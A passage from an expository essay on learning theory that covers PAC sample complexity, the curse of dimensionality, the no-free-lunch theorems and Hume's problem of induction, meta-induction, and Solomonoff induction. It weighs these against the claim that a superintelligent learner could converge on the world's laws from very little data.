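A more ingenious learner might need fewer examples than these formulas give. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, sets out the limit on such savings. For ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100, every learner needs at least

max( (d − 1)/(32ε), ((1 − ε)/ε) × ln(1/δ) )

examples. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved the first part in 1989. Take d points that the class can label in every possible way, put most of the probability on one of them and spread a small multiple of ε over the rest. Nearly every example then repeats the common point. Until the learner has seen a good share of the rare ones, it can only guess the labels of the others, because every combination of labels is still possible. The second part applies to two rules that differ only on a case that comes up with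 probability ε. Before that case appears in the sample, the two rules fit equally well.

For the programs of up to 1,000 bits, suppose that the programming language needs 100 bits of overhead and that a program can use the other 900 to store a table of labels. The VC dimension is then at least 900, and no learner can guarantee 1% error with 99% reliability from fewer than about 2,800 examples. The number of examples required is therefore between about 2,800 and 70,000. Extreme intelligence can reduce the number within that range, but it cannot go below 2,800 if the guarantee must cover every program in the class.

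For about a quarter of a century, the best general upper bound exceeded the lower bound by a factor that grew with log(1/ε). Hanneke removed it, building on an idea of Hans Simon. The best possible learner therefore needs a number of examples of order

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

meaning that the number always lies between two fixed multiples of this expression. Fitting the data is not always enough to achieve it. For some classes, as *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) explains, a learner that outputs an arbitrary rule consistent with its examples may need the extra logarithmic factor. Hanneke's learner instead trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data and lets them vote. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, an older and widely taught method that trains rules on random resamples of the data, does as well.

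Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, simplified the method further. Their learner splits the data into three equal parts, fits a rule to each and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the three rules are wrong, and rules fitted to separate data rarely make the same mistake. But "optimal" here refers to how the number of examples needed grows. The constant in their guarantee is ten million, so for half-planes at 1% it requires 7.6 billion examples, compared with 24,800 from the 1989 formula. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many examples a learner needs in practice.

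When no rule in the class is perfect, the optimal order is (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², a result that Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, credits to Michel Talagrand's work of 1994. This describes the worst case, in which even the best rule makes many mistakes. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner that is optimal, up to a very large constant, at every level of imperfection. If the best rule's error is L*, their learner's additional error after m examples is at most a constant times

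√( L* × (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a tolerance of 1% and a best rule in the hypothesis class that errs 10% of the time, the first term requires about ten times as many examples as the second. If the best rule errs 1% of the time or less, the number of examples needed at the same tolerance is of the same order of magnitude as if the class contained a perfect rule.

Learning may take many examples even when the labels contain no noise. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) consider labels that follow a fixed rule outside the class. The number of examples needed then depends on the class's diameter, the largest number of cases on which two of its rules disagree. If the diameter is finite, a learner that also memorises the labels it has seen can manage with roughly 1/ε examples. If it is infinite,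 as it is for half-planes, the number needed still grows at least as fast as 1/ε². A complicated deterministic rule can look like coin flipping to a learner with only crude hypotheses, and choosing the better of two such hypotheses is then much like telling apart two coins with slightly different biases.

### Many inputs at once

Many empirical questions ask for a quantity that depends on several others, such as a crop's yield as a function of rainfall, temperature and soil. Suppose the learner knows only that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that its steepness never exceeds some limit. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone established the best rates that any method can guarantee for problems of this kind. With noisy measurements and k inputs, the root-mean-square error after n observations falls in proportion to

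n^(−1/(2 + k)).

With one input, halving the error takes 2³ = 8 times as much data, the figure given earlier for an unknown curve. With ten inputs, halving the error takes 2¹², or about 4,000 times as much, and cutting it to a quarter takes about 17 million times as much. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

A simple method explains these numbers. It divides the range of each input into short intervals, which splits the input space into cells, and estimates the function in each cell by averaging the observations there. The function varies within a cell by an amount proportional to the cell's width, so halving the error from this variation means halving the width. With k inputs, this splits every cell into 2ᵏ smaller ones. By the square-root law, each smaller cell needs four times as many observations as an old cell did to halve the error from noise, so the total rises by a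 factor of 4 × 2ᵏ. Stone's result shows that no method can improve on this rate for the class as a whole.

A limit on steepness alone is not enough to learn much about a world with many variables, but the world usually has more structure. If a function of ten inputs has five bounded derivatives instead of one, so that its slope, curvature and so on also change gradually, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4,000 times.

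Sparsity, where only a few of the inputs matter, can help even more. Suppose that a disease depends on 5 of 20,000 genes, each either active or inactive, through any yes-or-no rule. There are about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose the five genes and 2³² rules for each choice, so ln|H| is at most 67. If one of these rules predicts the disease perfectly, about 7,200 patients are enough for 1% error with 99% reliability. The 19,995 irrelevant genes add only 45 to the logarithm, which accounts for about 4,500 of those patients, though checking every choice of five genes would take a huge amount of computation. Valiant had already wanted the resources needed for learning to depend on how many variables matter in natural examples, not on how many the learner could have considered.

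Symmetry can reduce the number of inputs. Six numbers describe the positions of two bodies, but if the strength of their attraction stays the same when the pair is moved or rotated, it depends only on the distance between them. Halving the error then takes 8 times as much data instead of 256. Symmetry can also make each observation more informative. If the order of ten inputs makes no difference, one observation gives the result for up to 3.6 million rearrangements, although each halving of the error still takes 4,000 times as much data.

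The learner does not have to know in advance which structure is present. For classes of equal size, considering a thousand possible structures instead of one raises ln|H| by at most 6.9, which at 1% error means at most 690 more examples. A learner that can think of many plausible structures therefore needs few extra examples to include them all, and this is probably a large part of why some scientists are faster than others. But assuming these structures reduces the number of examples needed only if one of them is present, or nearly so.

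### Worst cases and real problems

A PAC guarantee must hold even for the hardest source of examples and the hardest rule in the class. In the lower bound for 1,000-bit programs, the hard rules were programs that store arbitrary tables of labels. Nobody expects the laws of physics to look like that, so the bound does not show that a learner needs 2,800 examples to find a particular 1,000-bit law.

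The worst source also changes with the sample size, because the proof makes the rare points rarer as the learner gets more data, whereas a real source stays the same. Suppose there are 100 equally common cases and any labelling of them is possible, so that d is 100. After 1,000 examples the learner has probably seen every case, and its average error is about 0.002%. The worst-case formula for the same d and sample size rules out any guarantee better than 0.3%. The error here falls exponentially with the number of examples. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in the early 1990s found learning much faster than PAC theory describes, and theorists have since proved exponential rates under particular assumptions.

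The gap between the classical bounds and actual performance is widest for large neural networks, programs with millions or billions of adjustable weights. Their VC dimension grows with the number of weights. If the VC dimension is a million, no learner can guarantee an error of 12.5% for the whole class from fewer than 250,000 examples. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has only 60,000. Yet, as Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, networks far too large for the classical bounds to guarantee good performance fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new cases.

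Learning can succeed without a guarantee, but the success is then unexplained. Zhang and others (2017) showed that the size of the class cannot explain it. They gave the training images random labels, and the same networks learned those too, although nothing in the labels could carry over to new images. The difference between success and failure on new images must therefore lie partly in the data. In *Overfitting has a limitation*, Suzuki and Wang (2025) prove a bound that ignores the size of the network and depends only on the Rényi entropy of the source, a measure of how evenly the source spreads its probability over possible cases. But the amount of data required grows exponentially with this entropy. For a source spread evenly over a trillion images, the bound would require something like a trillion examples, so it probably gives no useful assurance for photographs either, since they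 hardly ever repeat.

A common explanation is that training favours simple rules among all those that fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of rules, while the newer explanations concern the simplicity of a single rule, such as having small weights or a short description. In their view, no theorem yet connects that kind of simplicity to success on new cases.

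Engineers can avoid the question by testing a finished network on examples it has not seen. If the rule is chosen before the test begins, the class has one member and ln|H| is zero. Getting about 460 fresh examples right is then enough, because a rule with an error above 1% would pass such a test less than 1% of the time. This is true whether the learner found the rule by long training or by a guess. Excellent prior knowledge could therefore replace nearly all of the 70,000 examples for the 1,000-bit programs, but the 460 test examples would still be needed unless the people relying on the rule trust the prior knowledge itself.

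## Why no learner succeeds without assumptions

The guarantees for learning from examples all began with assumptions, such as a limited class of rules or an unchanging source. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what could justify such assumptions. Bread has always nourished people, so they expect the next loaf to nourish them too. They are assuming that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic cannot prove this, because the next loaf could be poisonous without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because using the past as evidence about the future already assumes that the two are alike. Philosophers call this the problem of induction.

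In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added that the future can resemble the past in many incompatible ways. Call a thing "grue" if it is first examined before 2030 and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well, but they predict different colours for the first emerald dug up in 2030. Another million green emeralds before then would leave the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. The date in grue's definition is not a reason to reject it, because someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with the colours swapped) would need a date to define green. The preference for green is an inductive bias that does not come from the data.

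### Averaging over every possible labelling

The no-free-lunch theorems formalize these arguments. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate them with oatmeal. A bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or bland. Suppose a learner has tried five kinds and found them all bland. Each of the other three could be tasty or bland, which leaves 2³ = 8 possibilities, all consistent with the data. The table shows how many of the three a learner gets right in each case if it predicts that all are bland, or if it predicts tasty, bland, tasty.

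| True tastes of the three untried kinds | Right if it predicts bland, bland, bland | Right if it predicts tasty, bland, tasty |
|---|---|---|
| bland, bland, bland | 3 | 1 |
| bland, bland, tasty | 2 | 2 |
| bland, tasty, bland | 2 | 0 |
| bland, tasty, tasty | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, bland, bland | 2 | 2 |
| tasty, bland, tasty | 1 | 3 |
| tasty, tasty, bland | 1 | 1 |
| tasty, tasty, tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

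Every other way of predicting has the same average. For any untried kind, the labelings form pairs that differ only in how that kind tastes. The learner has seen the same five bowls in both labelings of a pair, so it makes the same prediction in both and is right in exactly one. It therefore gets each untried kind right in half of the labelings, which gives an average of 1.5 right out of 3. This is true whatever the first five kinds taste like, so the average is also 1.5 over all 256 labelings of the eight kinds.

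Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general theorem. It concerns a learner's error on inputs outside its training data. For yes-or-no labels, if f ranges over all possible labelings and the learner sees m examples, then

average over all f of E[error on unseen inputs | f, m] = ½

whatever the learner does with its examples.

Cross-validation is a standard way of choosing between learning methods. The user repeatedly holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and picks the method that predicts the held-back part best. By Wolpert's theorem, picking the method that predicts it *worst*, or anti-cross-validation, does equally well on average. In the oatmeal example, suppose one method predicts whichever taste has been more common and the other predicts the opposite. After five bland bowls, cross-validation picks the first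 method and predicts that the other three kinds are bland, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and predicts that they are tasty. Each gets all three right in one of the eight labelings and all three wrong in another, and both average 1.5 correct predictions.

The theorem depends on how errors are scored. Wolpert (1995) notes that under squared error, some learners do better than others even without any assumptions. A learner that always gives a 50% probability that a bowl is tasty has a squared error of 0.25 on every bowl. A learner that always commits to 0% or 100% has an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5 over all labelings. The first learner therefore does better on average, even though it has learned nothing from the bowls it tried.

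### One problem that defeats a given learner

In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove another no-free-lunch theorem, this one stated without averaging. For any learner that sees fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a source of inputs and a noiseless labelling rule for which the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. In *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, Hirata (2025) formalises this theorem so that a computer can check the proof.

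Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory Lecture 4*, derives it in a few lines from the averaging argument. Suppose that all inputs are equally common and that a coin flip decides each label. The next input is new to the learner with probability at least 1/2, and the learner then errs half the time, so its average error is at least 1/4. An average over labelings cannot exceed all of its members. At least one particular labelling must therefore give the learner an average error of 1/4 or more over its possible samples. Let q be the probability, under that labelling, that the error is at least 1/8. The error is never more than 1, so

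1/4 ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/8,

which gives q ≥ 1/7.

When the possible inputs greatly outnumber the examples, the learner's error can be much higher than 1/8. An exercise in the textbook extends the proof to domains at least k times as large as the sample, where the learner's average error on some problem is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). For example, forty yes-or-no features make about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so a learner with a million examples has an average error of at least 49.9999% on some problem.

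A different learner can solve the same problem easily. If its hypothesis class has only 1,000 rules and the true rule is one of them, 71 examples are enough for an error of at most 1/8 with probability 6/7, by the formula for finite classes. The theorem therefore implies that a learner that does well on one problem must do badly on some other problem that another learner could solve, but not that any particular problem is hard.

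The averaging form and the worst-case form support different conclusions. The averaging form ranks all learners equally, but only if every labelling has equal weight or the weights have a similar symmetry. The worst-case form needs no weights and allows that some learners may be better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results of the philosopher Gordon Belot on learners that predict an endless sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. For various standards of success, Belot proved that every computable learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others, so no computable learner is best. He also proved that every such learner has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the original fails.

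### Statistical tests that need assumptions

Statisticians met the same obstacle decades before the no-free-lunch theorems. In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that no useful test of an average is possible if the observations could come from any distribution. Suppose a test of whether an average is zero may raise a false alarm in at most 5% of samples, for every distribution whose average is zero. One source always produces the number 1. A second source also produces 1, except that at random, once in a million observations on average, it produces −999,999. The second source has an average of exactly zero, so the test may reject zero for it at most 5% of the time. But 99.9% of samples of 1,000 observations from the second source contain only ones, just like every sample from the first. The test can therefore reject zero for the first source at most about 5.1% of the time, even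 though its average is 1. A larger sample does not help, because the rare value could be even rarer and further from zero.

In the drug trial, researchers knew that individual changes in blood pressure have a standard deviation of 10 points, which ruled out such extreme values. If they had known only that no patient's pressure changes by more than 100 points, the standard deviation could have been as large as 100. This weaker assumption is safer, but they would have needed about 19,200 patients per group instead of 193 for the same guarantee.

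Some questions can be answered with weaker assumptions than others. The same learner could estimate the median, the value that half of the observations fall below. In 1,000 independent observations sorted by size, the range from the 469th to the 532nd contains the true median about 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. One extreme value in a million hardly changes the median, so the learner can ignore it. But someone setting the price of flood insurance needs the average loss, and rare disasters may account for most of it.

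Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved a similar result for conditional independence in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once you know Z, Y gives no further information about X. For example, a researcher might ask whether coffee consumption still predicts heart disease among people who smoke exactly the same amount. When all three variables are continuous, a test that limits false alarms to 5% for every conditionally independent distribution will detect any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

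Conditional independence is hard to test when Z is continuous, because a continuous quantity has unlimited decimal places. Suppose that X and Y depend on each other given Z. Someone could build a nearly identical world in which the remote decimals of Z encode X. In that world the exact value of Z reveals X, so Y adds no information about X, and the two are conditionally independent given Z. There are infinitely many possible codes, and no test can check for all of them with a finite sample. Ruling out such a code is an assumption about the world, even for smoking records, where nobody expects one. Shah and Peters's own test therefore requires that the researcher can predict X and Y from Z with reasonable accuracy, which is possible if, for instance, both change smoothly with Z.

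### Does the average describe a world of noise?

The sceptical reading of these theorems is that nobody can justify trusting one learning method over another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote the computer scientist Cullen Schaffer, who published a version of the averaging theorem in 1994, as concluding that methods for unseen cases "cannot be justified rigorously". Wolpert had already argued, in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that anyone who fits a rule to data and trusts it elsewhere is assuming something about the physical universe. Mathematically this seems right, and it corresponds to one half of Hume's argument, that logic alone cannot guarantee success. But the claim that no method can be proved to work without assumptions is much weaker than the claim that no method is better than the alternatives, which rests entirely on giving every labelling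 equal weight.

Giving equal weight to every labelling is a strong assumption, because it amounts to near certainty that the world has no pattern. If every sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes is equally likely, the probability that between 45% and 55% of the outcomes are yes is 99.8%. The learner must still give the next outcome even odds, however many it has seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by R. Bharat Rao and colleagues, who describe this as a uniformly random universe in which learning is impossible. Since nothing can be learned in such a universe, all learners do equally well.

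Random labels also explain how the averaging theorem can be true alongside the guarantees of learning theory. Wolpert scores learners only on unseen inputs, while PAC guarantees cover all inputs, but this difference is usually tiny. With 40 yes-or-no features, equally common inputs and a million examples, a new input is almost never one that the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a formula by which the two average errors then differ by less than one in a million. Now let the hypothesis class have 1,000 rules. Their bound for a learner that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes is

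expected error ≤ error of the best rule + √(ln 1,000 / (2 × 1,000,000)),

so the learner comes within 0.19 percentage points of the best rule on average. This holds for every labelling. But for nearly all labelings, every one of the 1,000 rules is wrong almost exactly half the time, and coming close to the best of them is worthless.

Suppose that one of these rules nevertheless gets 99% of the million examples right. A learner that considers all labelings equally likely must still expect the rule to get only half of the unseen inputs right, even though learning theory counts this result as excellent evidence that the rule is good. Wolpert concluded that good results on a large sample, even with a simple hypothesis class, do not by themselves make a low error on unseen inputs probable. Under equal weights, the probability of such a misleading sample is roughly 2 to the power of minus 920,000.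 The probability that the rule is right on 99% of all 1.1 trillion inputs is far smaller, roughly 2 to the power of minus a trillion, so the learner attributes the good result to coincidence.

Wolpert rejects the charge that he assumes a random universe. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), he describes equal weighting as only an analytical tool and points out that the result also holds on average over all possible priors. If one learner does better than another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. He therefore thinks that to justify a learning method, its users must say which labelings the real world favours, not just that it favours some.

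However, averaging over priors adds little, because the equally weighted average of all possible priors is itself the uniform prior. The calculation therefore repeats the original average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that Wolpert puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Anyone who claims that all learners are equivalent has to defend the weights behind that claim, and it is unclear what it means for the universe to assign probabilities to learning problems. Wolpert's demand for a specific assumption still applies whenever someone wants to trust a particular method in a particular case.

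Goldblum and others (2024) suggest such an assumption. They argue that real data are far more compressible than random data, and that neural networks share this bias toward low complexity. They found that networks designed for one kind of data, such as images, could compress data sets from seemingly unrelated fields, and that even untrained language models tend to produce low-complexity sequences. Compressible data are extremely rare among all possible data. A table of labels for 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 bits, and fewer than one in 10²⁹ such tables has a description at least 100 bits shorter. If real data are routinely that compressible, equal weights describe the world very poorly.

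This argument is itself inductive, since the compressible data all come from the past, so it does not solve Hume's problem of induction. It is still a reply to people who use the averaging theorem to predict that a general-purpose learner must fail in practice. Some theorists go further and propose a preference for short programs as a universal bias. Solomonoff induction, for example, is an idealised method that gives shorter programs more weight.

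### Learners that take their assumptions as an input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the sceptical reading misdescribes how many learning methods work. The theorems apply to procedures that draw conclusions from data alone, but many standard methods need a second input, which they call a model. A Bayesian method needs a prior, and a method that picks the rule with the fewest mistakes needs a hypothesis class. Without a model, such a method has no output, so it makes no sense to ask whether the method itself suits the world. The user can instead ask whether the method makes good use of the model, and learning theory often proves that it does.

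Their treatment of cross-validation shows what this achieves. Suppose that a user trains 1,000 candidate methods on half of 10,000 examples and chooses the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the other half. The expected error is then at most

√(ln 1,000 / 10,000) ≈ 2.6 percentage points

above that of the best candidate. By the same proof, choosing the candidate with the most mistakes gives an expected error at most 2.6 points below that of the *worst* candidate. Choosing the worst can therefore beat choosing the best only if all the candidates are within about 5 points of one another, in which case the choice hardly matters. Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation*, analysed numerical examples to show that cross-validation is no exception to the no-free-lunch rule. Relative to a set of candidates that differ substantially, though, it is clearly the better of the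 two procedures, provided that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source.

The user still has to justify the model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw here on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accuses Hume of confusing the claim that every inference from data needs some assumption with the claim that every inference needs the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The second claim does not follow from the first. A doctor extrapolating from a drug trial relies on facts about human bodies, and an astronomer relies on facts about telescopes. Each can check such facts separately, but the checks rely on further assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this regress eventually leads back to Hume's problem.

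They also concede that their answer fits deep learning badly. Choosing a large neural network hardly restricts the hypothesis class, so most of the inductive bias seems to come from the training procedure. Nobody chose that bias explicitly, and the network's users cannot easily inspect it. It is therefore hard to say what assumptions the network makes, let alone whether they are justified, and this is the kind of learner people usually have in mind when they discuss rapid convergence.

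### Following the methods with the best record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks that Hume's problem has a solution that needs no assumption about nature. In his book *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019) he proposes meta-induction, which means keeping track of how well each available prediction method has done and giving more weight to the more successful ones. The justification comes from a branch of mathematics known as prediction with expert advice. In a standard result of this kind, each prediction is a probability and its error lies between 0 and 1. A suitable weighting of K methods then guarantees, after T predictions,

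total error ≤ total error of the best method + √(T × ln K / 2).

With ten methods and 1,000 predictions, the extra error is at most 34 in total, or an average of 3.4 percentage points per prediction. After 100,000 predictions, the average is at most 0.34 points. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of events, including one that an opponent designs to mislead the learner. Schurz adds that scientific induction has had the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist has good reason to rely on it now.

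The weighting has to be gradual, because a rule that copies whichever method is currently ahead can do worse than either method. If two methods take turns being right, and ties go the wrong way, the rule is always one step late and so wrong every time, while each method is right half the time. Wolpert illustrates the idea with this simpler rule, but his claim that it always beats sticking with either of two methods is too strong.

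Wolpert's main reply is that meta-induction is still subject to the averaging theorem. Averaged over all possible sequences, a meta-inductivist is right half the time, like everyone else. This does not contradict the guarantee. When the outcomes are random, the best of ten unrelated methods gets about 52.4% of 1,000 predictions right by luck, so a learner that is right 50% of the time is within the 3.4 points that the guarantee allows. Wolpert classes the guarantee as a comparison of methods on the same sequence, and he accepts that such comparisons can favour one method over another. For instance, one method might beat its rival slightly in most worlds and lose badly in a few. Conventional Bayesian decision theory compares methods only by their average performance, so he denies that a head-to-head advantage is a reason to prefer a method.

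The two also disagree about which prior would be neutral. Schurz prefers to give equal probability to every frequency of an outcome instead of every sequence of outcomes. After five bland bowls of oatmeal, a learner with his prior gives the next one a 6/7 probability of being bland, while equal weights on sequences give 1/2. Wolpert objects that statistical physics successfully assigns equal probability to every detailed arrangement of a system's particles, which corresponds to weighting sequences equally. But physicists trust that assignment because experiments support it, so they learned by induction that it works. The assignment also applies to particles under known laws, whereas a learner facing an unfamiliar problem does not know the laws.

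Schurz's guarantee seems to be a sound reason to follow the best available method, even for someone who has no idea what the world is like. It is a much weaker answer to Hume, because it does not guarantee that any available method is good. A more capable learner could track far more methods with little added error, but someone would still have to supply one that works. Going from ten methods to a million raises the extra error after 1,000 predictions only from 3.4 to 8.3 points per prediction.

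### Consequences for the claim of rapid convergence

The no-free-lunch theorems refute one version of the rapid convergence claim, that a sufficiently intelligent mind can work out how the world works from data alone. A learner that treats all labelings of unseen inputs as equally likely does no better than chance on them, however fast it thinks and however much data it has seen. If a superintelligence could learn gravity from a few frames of a falling apple, it would be mainly because something had already led it to favour the right kind of theory.

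The no-free-lunch theorems do not limit how fast a learner can learn when its assumptions fit the world. If all eight kinds of oatmeal taste alike and the learner assumes so, it can learn how all eight taste from one bowl. The theorems also do not imply that learning stops anywhere near human performance. They apply to people too, and people still discovered general relativity. An argument that these theorems make superhuman science impossible would also rule out human science.

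However, strong assumptions do not guarantee that a fast answer is correct. A learner that wrongly assumes all kinds of oatmeal taste alike will be just as certain after one bowl, and it may be wrong about the other seven kinds.

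## Preferring simple hypotheses

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. Under this prior, every computer program is a possible explanation of the data, and shorter programs have more weight. A learner that uses this prior makes few errors whenever a short program can describe the source of the data. The theorem that proves this is probably the best mathematical support for the claim of rapid convergence.

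### A weighted vote of all programs

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence of bits one at a time. The sequence can be any digital record, such as a webcam stream. The user chooses a general-purpose computer, called the reference machine. To predict the next bit, the learner runs every program on this machine and keeps those whose output begins with the data so far. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, which is the probability of typing it by flipping a coin for each bit. The learner's probability that the next bit is a 1 is the share of the remaining weight on programs that print a 1 next.

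Suppose only three programs reproduce the data so far. One is 10 bits long and prints a 0 next, while the others are 12 and 15 bits long and print a 1. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 8 : 1, so the learner predicts a 0 with probability 32/41, or 78%. If the next bit is a 1, the 10-bit program drops out, and the 12-bit program has 8/9 of the remaining weight.

The full method uses infinitely many programs and can also handle noisy data. In another version, each program gives a probability for the next bit instead of printing it, and the learner adjusts the programs' weights by Bayes's rule. The two versions define the same family of predictors (Sterkenburg, *Solomonoff Induction*, 2026).

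The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The first trillion digits of π have a low K, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because no program much shorter than the record can produce it. For a noisy source, K is the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities.

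### A limit on the total error

Suppose the data contain no noise and the shortest program that prints them has K bits. The programs that fit the data start with a total weight of at most 1, and this total never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, because the shortest program always fits. Whenever the learner puts at least half of the remaining weight on the wrong bit, it loses those programs and the total falls by at least half. This can happen at most K times, so if K is 10,000, the learner makes at most 10,000 wrong predictions, however long the stream runs.

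With a noisy source, even a perfect predictor can only give probabilities. The error at each step is then the difference between the learner's probability that the next bit is a 0 and the source's own probability. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if the data come from any computable source μ (mu), then

sum over all steps of the expected squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2 / 2.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound in this form. The proof resembles the argument for data without noise. The source's program has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the learner assigns any run of data at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the source does. The evidence for the source over the learner's predictions therefore never exceeds K bits, or K × ln 2 in natural logarithms. By Pinsker's inequality, each step adds at least twice the squared error to this evidence on average,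 so the expected squared errors add up to at most half of K × ln 2.

For a source with a K of 10,000 bits, the total is at most about 3,470. A step with an error of 0.5 or more contributes at least 0.25, so the learner can expect at most about 13,900 such steps over all time. By comparison, 13,900 bits is less than 1/500 of a webcam frame.

There are about 10³⁰¹⁰ programs of ten thousand bits or fewer, which is about the length of a 200-word paragraph, and the learner does not need to know in advance which of them is right. PAC guarantees also require independent observations from an unchanging source, but here the source can have trends, seasons and a long memory, as long as some program describes them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the convergence rapid because, for data without noise, the error at step t is below 1/t at all but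 a vanishing fraction of steps.

A related guarantee holds for any data, even if the source is not computable. It scores predictors by their log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what actually happened. An outcome predicted at 50% adds 1 bit to the loss, and one predicted at 10% adds 3.3 bits. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the total loss of such a mixture exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most log₂(1/w), where w is that predictor's initial weight. If a scientist's entire method of forecasting fits into a program of 10,000 bits, the scientist's total loss can never be more than about 10,000 bits lower than that of Solomonoff's learner.

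### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If a drug harms patients only after ten years, a learner watching them may predict almost perfectly for ten years and then make a burst of errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) gives a bound on the errors still to come after the learner has seen part of the stream. This second bound depends on how much better the true source would predict the rest of the stream than the learner will. A learner that does not know the source cannot calculate this, so it cannot use the bound to tell how many errors are still ahead.

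Small errors can also last a long time. Suppose a coin has a 51% chance of heads, and the program for such a coin is 20 bits longer than the program for a fair one. Each flip provides so little evidence that the learner typically needs about 69,000 flips before it considers the two programs equally likely. Until then it mostly predicts 50%. Its squared error is only 0.0001 per flip, which adds up to about 7 over those flips, the limit the formula gives for 20 bits. The learner can therefore predict well the whole time without settling whether the coin is fair.

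Some hypotheses always predict the stream equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If programs based on Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity produce the same webcam pixels, and Einstein's is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth of Newton's. The theorem concerns the learner's predictions of the bits it will receive, which can be excellent even when most of the weight is on the wrong law.

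The K in the theorem is also larger than the length of the laws of physics. A reader attributed to Yudkowsky an estimate of 500 bits for those laws. If K were 500 bits, the total squared error would be at most 173, with fewer than 700 steps of large error. But a program that predicts a webcam's stream must also specify where the camera is, how its lens and sensor turn light into bits, and what is in front of it. About 69 bits are enough to locate the camera to within one square millimetre of the Earth's surface. Describing the scene takes far more. A compressed photograph of an ordinary room might take 500,000 bits, and if the program has to include them all, the bound allows nearly 700,000 steps of large error.

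That is still less than a tenth of the bits in a single raw frame, so having to describe the room does not by itself make learning slow. The program could instead treat the details of the room as random. K would then be much smaller, but the source's predictions of those details would be poor, and the theorem only guarantees that the learner's predictions will approach the source's. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) similarly argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that when several sources could have produced the same data, it is unclear which should count as μ, and so how much of the data counts as noise.

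### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with an interpreter, a program that translates them. Switching computers therefore changes K by at most the length of an interpreter, a result known as the invariance theorem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that when the data contain no noise, switching computers changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

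However, the constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, a machine could copy its program straight to the output unless the program begins with a particular million-bit password, in which case it runs the rest of the program normally. This machine is still general-purpose, so the convergence theorem applies to it. But a source that needs 10,000 bits on an ordinary machine now needs 1,010,000. Nearly all the initial weight belongs to programs that list the data, so for about the first million steps the learner gives the next bit almost even odds, no matter how obvious the pattern is. A longer password would delay learning further. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a general version of this result from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which shows that for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable reference machine can produce any probability distribution.

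A bad reference machine can permanently mislead a learner that acts, whereas it only delays one that just observes data. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts by Solomonoff induction and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. They show that under some universal priors AIXI explores too little and keeps its initial bias indefinitely. For instance, an agent whose prior implied that every experiment was fatal would run none, so it would never see the evidence against its prior. This matters for the claim of rapid convergence, which usually concerns a learner that chooses its own experiments.

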